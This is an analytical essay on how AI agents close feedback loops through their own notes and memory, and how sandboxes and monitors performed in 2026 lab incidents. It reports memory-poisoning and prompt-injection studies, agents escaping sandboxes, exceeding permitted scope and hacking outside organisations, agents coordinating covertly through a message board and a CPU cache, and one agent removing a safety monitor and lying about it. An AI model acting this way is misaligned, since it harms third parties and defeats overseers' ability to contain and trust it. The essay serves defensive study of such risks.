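The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. If a tester starts each of 3,000 sessions with an empty memory, the result applies only to an agent with an empty memory. In use, session 250 starts with notes from the 249 sessions before it. To test that, the tester has to treat a whole history as one trial. If each history is 250 sessions, roughly a working year, 3,000 sessions provide only 12 trials. If none of the 12 contains a failure, the exact form of the rule still allows a 22 per cent chance of at least one failure in a year of use.

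The wording of the notes may also matter. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), an AI rewrote harmful requests in 25 ways without changing their meaning, and the rewrites could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An agent that writes its own notes rewords part of its input every day. Users also change the inputs, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a benchmark score does not estimate how a chatbot performs in deployment, because users adapt to the chatbot, which then helps generate its own data.

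Failures can also appear late. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined whether accumulating memory can make an agent less safe even without an attacker. It found that safety training wore off and that agents began to rely on shortcuts that had coincided with past success. In one experiment, safety stayed level until it collapsed at round 60, so a 50-round test would not have detected the problem.

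Even a single session contains a small closed loop, because an agent reads its own transcript as it works. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gave six small language models a transcript containing a failed tool call and its error message. The models became more likely to write the same call again, and repeated it exactly on 19 per cent of items, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text, and the error message made little difference.

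### Forecasts that change what they predict

The theory of closed loops is clearest for forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative.

Suppose a town starts publishing a daily forecast of visitors to its beach. A high forecast attracts food stalls and extra buses, which attract more visitors, so the number of visitors averages 10,000 plus half the forecast. Before the town published forecasts, the average was 10,000, so a forecast of 10,000 looks accurate on the old data. Once the town publishes that forecast, 15,000 people come on average, and the forecast is 5,000 too low.

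The town can retrain the model on the new data, publish the new forecast, and repeat. The table shows what happens if the forecast counts for half its value, as above, or for 1.2 times its value.

| Round | Forecast (factor 0.5) | Visitors | Forecast (factor 1.2) | Visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
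| 10 | 19.98 | 19.99 | 260 | 322 |

With a factor of 0.5, each retraining halves the error and the forecast settles at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With a factor of 1.2, each retraining increases the error by a fifth, so the forecast never settles. On a real beach, the error would stop growing once the beach was full.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. The data follow a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the published model, and retraining picks the θ that would have done best on the latest data. Three numbers decide what happens:

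- ε limits how strongly the model affects the data. If the parameters change by an amount d, the distribution moves by at most εd.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss (the measure of error) can change when the parameters or the data change.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining settles if

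ε < γ/β

For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below 1. The beach has ε = 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, so only the first meets the condition. If the condition fails, retraining may also make the forecast swing back and forth. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least a half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

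A forecast that has settled can still cause harm. If the beach can safely hold 16,000 people, the accurate forecast of 20 causes overcrowding every day. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on a model that maximises its own expected loss, which the designers wanted to minimise.

Hardt (2026) later relaxed the condition in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* by adding a penalty δ on large forecasts, which divides every retrained forecast by 1 + δ. The forecast then settles whenever the factor is smaller than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, however, the settled forecast is always half the true number. For the beach with a factor of 1.2, it is 12,500 when 25,000 people come. Hardt shows how to correct for this after observing two rounds of retraining, provided that the strength of the feedback stays constant. The method is useful for ranking videos, where only the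 order matters, but an agent's effect on its surroundings is unlikely to stay constant or to be described by one number.

### Systems that learn to change their inputs

Attracting crowds does not help the beach model do its task. But a learning system can do better at its task by changing its inputs, and some training methods reward it for that. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. For example, a news site can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its readers better or by making them more predictable.

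Two small tests check whether a program has a reason to alter its future inputs. In one, a program forecasts two random quantities that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second, the first becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. In the other test, an action gains half a point now and loses a full point one step later. A program that considers only the present takes the half point. This is the desired behavior, because such a program has no reason to alter its future inputs.

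Ordinary training methods passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed. The selection step favoured copies that happened to have improved their own future conditions, although nobody had changed the task or the measure of success. Q-learning, which has no selection step, also failed in three of five runs of the second test.

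The third experiment simulated a news site. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the predictions sooner, but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in programs that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, so testing weaker versions would not have revealed it. The experiments used toy worlds designed to make the inputs easy to influence. They show that changing the training method can be enough to create the problem, but not how common it is in real products.

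### How a harmless note becomes an instruction

The coding agent's notes close the loop without any retraining. Suppose a customer's bug report mentions that the tests pass only with the login check turned off:

1. On Monday, the agent reads the report and writes in its notes that the login check should be off for tests. The boundary permits this, because the notes are in the shared folder.
2. On Thursday, a new session reads the notes next to the programmer's own conventions. The bug report is gone, and nothing marks the sentence as a customer's remark.
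3. The agent turns off the login check, the tests pass, and it uploads the result to the company's project, as it is allowed to.

Every step obeys the rules, and the customer may have meant no harm. The arrangement can also get around Meta's Rule of Two, which counts properties within one session. Monday's session takes untrusted input but has no access to the company's systems. Thursday's session has that access and takes no untrusted input other than the notes, which should count as untrusted.

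In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. In one case, an imported note told the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. They then removed the note and asked for an ordinary summary in a new session. They ran 288 such cases three times on each of four combinations of agent and model. Among the cases where the planted rule had entered the memory, agents followed it in the later session 59 to 76 per cent of the time. In 56 per cent, the agent followed the rule, finished the real task and did nothing visibly odd. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention.

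Yang and colleagues planted an instruction once, in the result of a tool call, and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems and used a second AI to refine the planted text by trial and error in a simulation. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the planted aim in at least one later session. In the last column, the tasks came from several fields and the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

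| Memory system | First version of the text | Refined version | Mixed tasks, full memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

A full memory helped because the planted text had to compete with other entries for retrieval, but only Letta stopped it completely. Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because when an agent acts on a planted instruction, the record of that session also goes into memory, with a copy of the instruction in it. With the first version of the text, 40 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved it from A-MEM retrieved at least one such copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries saying the same thing can look like an established requirement.

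*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that writing and retrieving memories freely improves an agent's performance on long tasks and also exposes it to more attacks. This makes the problem hard to eliminate through design.

### Other ways back in

Even if a company turns off its agent's memory feature, the agent's output can still return as input in several ways. Anthropic lists project instruction files, shared folders, and the directories where scheduled agents keep their state. An agent reloads whatever is in these places each time it starts.

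Some project files can trigger commands as well as inform the agent. Until Anthropic fixed the problem, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder, and those settings could include commands that ran automatically. The reports Anthropic received between mid-2025 and January 2026 concerned files that an outsider had put in a project. But an agent that can write to such a file can leave a command for its successor in the same way, and that command would run without any model reading it.

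A shared cache is a less obvious route. It keeps copies of downloaded files so that several agents do not each have to download them. If one agent can alter a copy, the others receive the altered version under the original name.

Agents also read messages, including ones nobody addressed to them. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used their own message board. At Anthropic, staff posted the prompt from the credential-theft exercise in an internal chat for colleagues to discuss, and someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anthropic added a marker string to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

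The slowest route is training. If the company later trains its next coding agent on the company's code, the training data will include the current agent's repairs.

### Training on one's own output

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, separated the effect of the loop from the effect of machine-written text. Their models keep learning while in use by adjusting some of their weights after every 1,024 tokens. Each model first read a stretch of a human-written book and then generated 105 chunks of text. One copy kept what it learned from its own chunks, and another discarded it. At intervals, they tested how well each copy predicted real text from elsewhere in the same book.

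Learning from its own output worsened the smallest model's predictions by 3.01 nats, a logarithmic unit, so it gave the correct next token about 20 times less probability, on average, than it would have otherwise. The middle-sized model worsened by 6 nats and the largest by 0.4. Little of this decline appeared in the first 8,000 or so generated tokens, the length of an earlier test of the method.

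To break the loop, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model write the text, while the learning copy studied it and updated itself as before. This removed more than 98 per cent of the damage in the two smaller models, the only ones tested this way. Most of the damage therefore came from the model's errors shaping the text it learned from next, rather than from the use of machine-written text in itself.

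Outside text also reduced the harm, if it came often enough. Replacing 33 of the 105 chunks with human-written ones left about 6 per cent of the harm when the replacements were evenly spaced, and about 60 per cent when they came in bunches.

Hardt reaches a compatible result for training successive models. If a fixed share of each new training set is fresh human data and the rest comes from the previous model, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. With 10 per cent fresh data, a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds. But if the developer never discards old generated data, the error shrinks extremely slowly. By Hardt's formula, the same reduction would take more than ten billion rounds if each round added as much data as the developer started with. Both figures assume that each model fits its data perfectly, so they are a better guide to whether the error shrinks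 than to how fast.

### Wiping the state

The most direct remedy is to delete everything the agent wrote once its session ends. When Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, runs code, each session gets a new file system. Anthropic acknowledges that this limits what Claude can do there, because it has no lasting workspace. Luo and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff. Resetting the smallest model's adjustable weights after every eight chunks cut the damage from 3.01 nats to 0.18, but kept only 44 per cent of the benefit the model could get from learning on real text.

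Milder cleaning of memory is unreliable. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that planted instructions often survive when a memory system shortens or summarises its entries, or ranks them by relevance. The paper recommends treating memory as part of the trusted base.

Even a complete wipe leaves the coding agent's work in place. Its repairs, comments and tests stay in the company's project, and the next session reads them. The programmer could delete those too, but then running the agent would have been pointless. Old versions of the project are also inputs, and Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

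### Logs, frozen inputs and separate stores

A write-once log accepts new entries and never lets anyone change or delete old ones. If it records every change to the agent's notes, the programmer can trace a bad note to the bug report it came from and restore an earlier version. But the log does not by itself stop the agent from acting on notes it wrote earlier, so a bad note stays in force until somebody reads the log. Making the notes themselves write-once would be worse, since the agent could then never correct a mistake. The log has few drawbacks beyond its storage needs and the loss of privacy.

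Freezing the inputs keeps them close to the ones used in testing. The programmer can give every session the same approved notes, the same library versions and an offline copy of the documentation, and keep anything the agent writes out of them. But frozen inputs go out of date, so the agent may install a library with a flaw that its developers fixed months ago. The agent also can't save what it learns for later sessions, such as the fact that a test is slow.

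Luo and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps some learning by testing each updated model on independent human-written text before keeping the update. This left a gap of 0.07 nats in the small model and none in the middle-sized one. If the update has to reach a score set in advance, the test is a fixed-rule check and needs no monitor. However, it measures only how well the model predicts text, which a planted instruction about login checks might not affect.

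A fixed check can also become less reliable as an agent learns, so it is safest for an agent that no longer changes. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposed changes to AI training and another predicted which of them would help. The predictor was reliable at first, but when the researchers left it unchanged while the proposer kept learning, the changes it ranked highest eventually did worse than the alternatives. A predictor that they kept updating did not have this problem.

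Separate stores keep one agent's bad notes away from the others, but 100 agents may each have to discover the same slow test. Each agent still reads its own notes, so it can still influence its own later inputs. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of feedback by moving their programs between copies of the environment at every step, so that no program benefited from the changes it had made. This worked well in the two small tests but not on the simulated news site.

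Labels are more selective than any of these measures. *Zombie Agents* recommends recording where each memory came from and applying rules to the actions it influences. A fixed rule could then keep any note based on a customer's text out of sessions that can upload code. But such labels spread. If the agent combines a customer's remark with its own findings, the new note needs the label too, and after a few months the rule might exclude most of what the agent knows from those sessions.

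None of this deals with slow changes in the work the agent hands in. Suppose it relaxes one of the project's 500 tests each week, always for a plausible reason, such as a timeout. After a year, 52 tests are weaker. Every upload has passed the automatic checks, partly because the agent has been editing them. The programmer can forbid changes to the tests, but then somebody else has to update them whenever the program changes. If the agent can still edit the tests, only someone who compares many sessions and judges whether the changes make sense together is likely to notice. Watching one session at a time probably isn't enough, since more than half of the eligible cases in Wang and colleagues' study looked like ordinary, finished work.

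## How have boundaries and monitors performed in practice?

The simplest monitor in an AI product is the user, who has to approve each risky step. Claude Code could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were programmers who could understand the commands. Usage data later showed that users approved about 93 per cent of the prompts, and Anthropic found that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

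An approval rate that high does not by itself prove carelessness, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 per cent. Staying careful is hard, though, because at that rate a programmer who saw 200 prompts a day would see a dangerous one only about once a working week, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones.

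Anthropic's first remedy was a fixed boundary, a sandbox that lets Claude Code read files and write inside the project folder but blocks network access by default. The agent doesn't need permission to act within these limits, so the number of permission prompts fell by 84 per cent. The programmer with 200 prompts a day would now see 32 and have more time to review each one, but might not use it.

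The second remedy, called auto mode, hands many approvals to a classifier. The classifier catches about 83 per cent of overeager actions, meaning steps that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which ten are overeager. The classifier stops about eight of the ten and also blocks about 40 harmless commands, so five out of six blocked commands are harmless. If an agent tried four different overeager actions and the classifier judged each independently, there would be about a 53 per cent chance that at least one got through. Anthropic recommends auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for it.

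Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to watch the general course of the work instead of each step. Anthropic doubts that this way of supervising will last, because agents are writing more complicated commands and people are starting to run several agents at once.

Claude Cowork's users are mostly office workers, and many of them could not judge a command even if they read it carefully. Anthropic therefore gave Cowork a virtual machine whose limits are always on. The case for passive containment here is more that the users would be weak monitors than that the boundary is strong.

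### When isolation blocks the view

The virtual machine also hid its contents from a more capable monitor, the endpoint detection software that many companies use to look for suspicious activity on their employees' computers. This software could detect only the hypervisor, which ran as a single process, and not what was happening inside it.

Event logs that administrators retrieve afterwards are a poor substitute for active monitoring when an agent misuses a permission. If planted text gets an agent to send data through an approved service, as happened in Cowork, the log records a successful, authorised request, and Anthropic says nothing in the log reveals the theft. Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this slows the agent down and sometimes misses an attack.

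Placing a monitor at the boundary avoids part of the conflict. Requests from Claude Code and Cowork pass through programs that enforce the network and file rules, and these programs can also examine the traffic. This shows what enters and leaves, but not what the agent's code does inside the boundary.

### A permitted service that reached too far

The models involved in the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories were more capable than those in the products and, in most cases, had fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes that had no internet access. So that the agents could install software, it let the sandboxes contact one internal service that supplied packages. That service could download from the internet.

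The boundary therefore held only if the service did nothing for the agents except supply packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used its internet access. Like Hardy's compiler, the service had more authority than the programs that used it.

OpenAI had also assumed that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. But the package service stored what agents wrote to it and let other agents read it, which made it one of Lampson's storage channels. On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent left a note there asking whether anyone had found a missing file. Agents later used the service to share weaknesses they had discovered and to divide up the work.

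The messages also changed what the agents did. One agent hesitated because it doubted it was allowed to attack a real company's systems. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, but this did not stop the rest.

Hard tasks contributed to the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck began to look for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

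OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, one team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. When the package service had an outage in early July, the people who handled it did not know how much this mattered. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

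OpenAI also had monitors that could have helped. These programs check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, for signs of misconduct. OpenAI ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since some agents wrote openly that the attack was probably unauthorised. But OpenAI had expanded the system after learning from the incident what to look for, so the monitors it had in July might have done less well.

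The tests also lacked the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. When OpenAI added these in a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left protections off to measure what the models could do, so it relied most on the sandbox when the models had the fewest other restraints.

### Tests that were online by mistake

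OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The test environment was connected to the internet from the start. It had been assumed to be offline because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied it, had misunderstood each other.

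The models could reach real systems without defeating a sandbox. The prompt told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they initially assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. The models differed in how they responded to evidence that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs and continued after recognising that the company's systems were real. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package that a security company's scanner installed, convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

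A simple connection test before each run would probably have revealed the mistake. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as intended). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) puts more blame on the models, for biased reasoning and for taking harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It also concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

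A wider search later found a fourth incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four happened in misconfigured tests from the same partner. Because one shared mistake explains all four, they are weak evidence of how often independent sandboxes fail.

Agents also exceeded their limits when they were deliberately given internet access. OpenAI describes a test by UK AISI, begun on 25 July, in which agents had live internet access so that they could download tools. The boundary around the targets was partly a written instruction in the prompt, which named the practice networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. UK AISI identified 19 events in which agents went outside the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another laboratory's models.

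### An alarm without a working stop

The next escape at OpenAI, on 20 September, came after the company had tightened its sandboxes and monitoring. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes an agent in training that had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The search tool it was given returned nothing useful. The agent then discovered that a misconfigured network service gave it limited outside access, which it used to consult a public chatbot. The boundary had depended on that service answering requests only from within.

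The monitor flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, and a person began to review it soon afterwards. The run should also have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm offers little protection if the stop is unreliable.

The incidents differ greatly in how long they lasted before the companies understood them.

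| Incident | Assumption that failed | What exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A permitted internal service would not extend the agents' reach | An alert about unusual use of credentials | 68 days from the first message between agents; 8 days from the first code run at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 July | The test environment was offline | A search of old transcripts | At least 12 weeks for the earliest case |
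| OpenAI, 20 September | A network service answered only from within | A live monitor of the agent's behaviour | Under 15 minutes, then about two and a half hours to stop the run |

Anthropic was similarly slow to discover the false police tip. Neither of the two victim organisations it managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion.

These cases suggest that live monitoring can shorten a delay from weeks to minutes. The evidence is thin, since only one incident in the table involved a live monitor of behaviour, and it was the mildest. The record is also biased because it contains only failures that somebody eventually discovered, so an agent that escaped and evaded the monitor might not appear in it.

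### Both companies move their models offline

Anthropic first responded by adding layers of protection, which it described on 31 August. It built a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. When it searched recent internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used.

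Anthropic also asked outside testers of its less restricted models to commit to a set of practices that combine passive containment, inspection and active monitoring:

- The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.
- The model should first try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and report if it succeeds.
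- Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do so.
- The prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model leaves the permitted scope.

On 9 October, after finding the cases on live websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic stopped using some public evaluations and moved others offline. It also tested new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions, and they stopped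 every one of the reported cases. That is a weak test because the developers already knew those cases, so it does not show whether the tools would stop a new trick.

As well as cutting off internet access, Anthropic plans to move its internal agents to centralised, isolated computers and check them more often with safety classifiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

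OpenAI announced a similar change on 23 October. According to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), its most advanced models now train in an "offline world" built from stored web pages. They can still practise searching, browsing and using applications, but they cannot affect real websites and may communicate only with approved agents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company says it will keep this arrangement until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". It has not said what those safeguards would be.

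OpenAI's offline environment is not air-gapped, because staff need some connections to other networks to run experiments and collect measurements. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation infeasible for this reason.

### What OpenAI's attackers found

OpenAI red-teamed the new boundary by having its own models attack it. It gave agents the code and configuration details of isolated copies of its infrastructure. The agents' goals were to reach an outside server, cross an internal security boundary, or pass information between environments that should have been separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens.

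After the July incident, OpenAI cut back the connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for logging, measurements and identity checks. "Our red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", the company wrote, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Each flaw gave the agents limited internet access. Some of the connections that supported monitoring at OpenAI therefore left openings in the boundary, whereas Cowork's virtual machine had blocked monitoring because it was closed.

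The agents also escaped from virtual machines by combining several flaws, and found errors in widely used software. OpenAI contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor. It reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is narrower than claiming that no route existed, because it depends on the monitors as well as the boundary.

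In one experiment, agents on separate virtual machines had to exchange test secrets without a network, and they did so through the cache of the processor they shared. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, one agent changed what the cache held and another timed the reloads, much as Mullen's programs did with memory on Multics.

In response, OpenAI added checks to its monitoring that look for models trying to coordinate. Separate processors would close this channel entirely, with the usual loss of efficiency. The checks have a reasonable chance of catching coordination because the agents in the experiment first had to agree on a code, and their reasoning or actions might reveal that. However, copies of one model might settle on the same code without discussing it.

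Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign continued. The fixes may have worked, or the agents may have run out of the ideas that models of their generation tend to have. OpenAI expects future models to find weaknesses that are unknown today. It now requires a large red-teaming effort before deciding whether an advanced training run or evaluation may go ahead.

The monitors have weaknesses too. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says its monitors currently catch every attempt to get around its security. Earlier in the year, a trial review by METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, found several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws that affected its product safeguards, but neither organisation has verified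 the repairs. The Vanguard USA also mentions a GPT-6 Astra agent that removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it, so a monitor that an agent can alter needs its own boundary to protect it.

### The price of each approach

OpenAI estimated in August that running a model with monitoring takes about 20 per cent more computing than running it without. The real figure varies a lot between tasks, and the estimate doesn't include the staff who have to answer alarms within half an hour.

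Boundaries mostly require time and engineering work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring, and paused it again for eleven days after the September escape. Anthropic had begun a similar effort in April, before its incidents came to light. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The company later admitted that it had overlooked its evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners.

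Isolation can also make a test less informative. Stored web pages cannot show how an agent behaves when a live site changes or another user replies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a broader example from July, when limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A developer that keeps a model completely offline until release may not discover some failures until customers are using it.

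Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that full air gaps would be worthwhile. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports his argument that research teams would have to work at the data centres, which are spread around the world. Adler also questions how much a company would benefit if it alone adopted an air gap, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI's offline world avoids most of the burden he describes because researchers can still work remotely, but some connections remain that an agent could attack.

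### Were the sandboxes simply badly built?

Many outsiders blamed the laboratories themselves. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September that almost every one of his posts on X drew five to ten comments asking why the company did not just disconnect its models. He replied that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building and changing the environments. He considered secure sandboxing difficult but achievable.

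BTW Media argues a more technical version of the criticism. Once a company removes a model's usual refusals and asks it to hack, every service the sandbox can contact becomes a target, whether or not its owners intended that. The environment therefore has to withstand the model's best attempts at hacking, which OpenAI's package service failed to do.

The record partly supports the critics. Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's September escape began with ordinary configuration errors. The July sandbox was dangerous because it had a shared service with internet access, which was also a known kind of risk. OpenAI has since removed some potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems. Better engineering would probably have prevented most of these incidents without anyone watching the agents.

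Yet OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Its attackers later found more such flaws after months of repairs, although they had the advantage of seeing the code. These failures are harder to blame on carelessness. They do not prove that a boundary must fail, because these were large, changing systems with many services attached, and nobody had formally verified them as a whole. A small, stable boundary might do much better.

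OpenAI has settled on using both sandboxes and monitors. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the July incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI still trains models without live internet access, and it now monitors all internal use of its advanced models with tools. It relies most on sandboxes and monitors together during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. A safety review must find the combined protections sufficient before a model can move from research to use by employees, and later by customers.

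A boundary and a monitor could still fail together, since a model skilled enough to find a way out may also be skilled enough to hide the attempt. OpenAI therefore also measures how easily its monitors can detect bad behaviour, because a model that writes down its intention to cheat is much easier to catch than one that doesn't.
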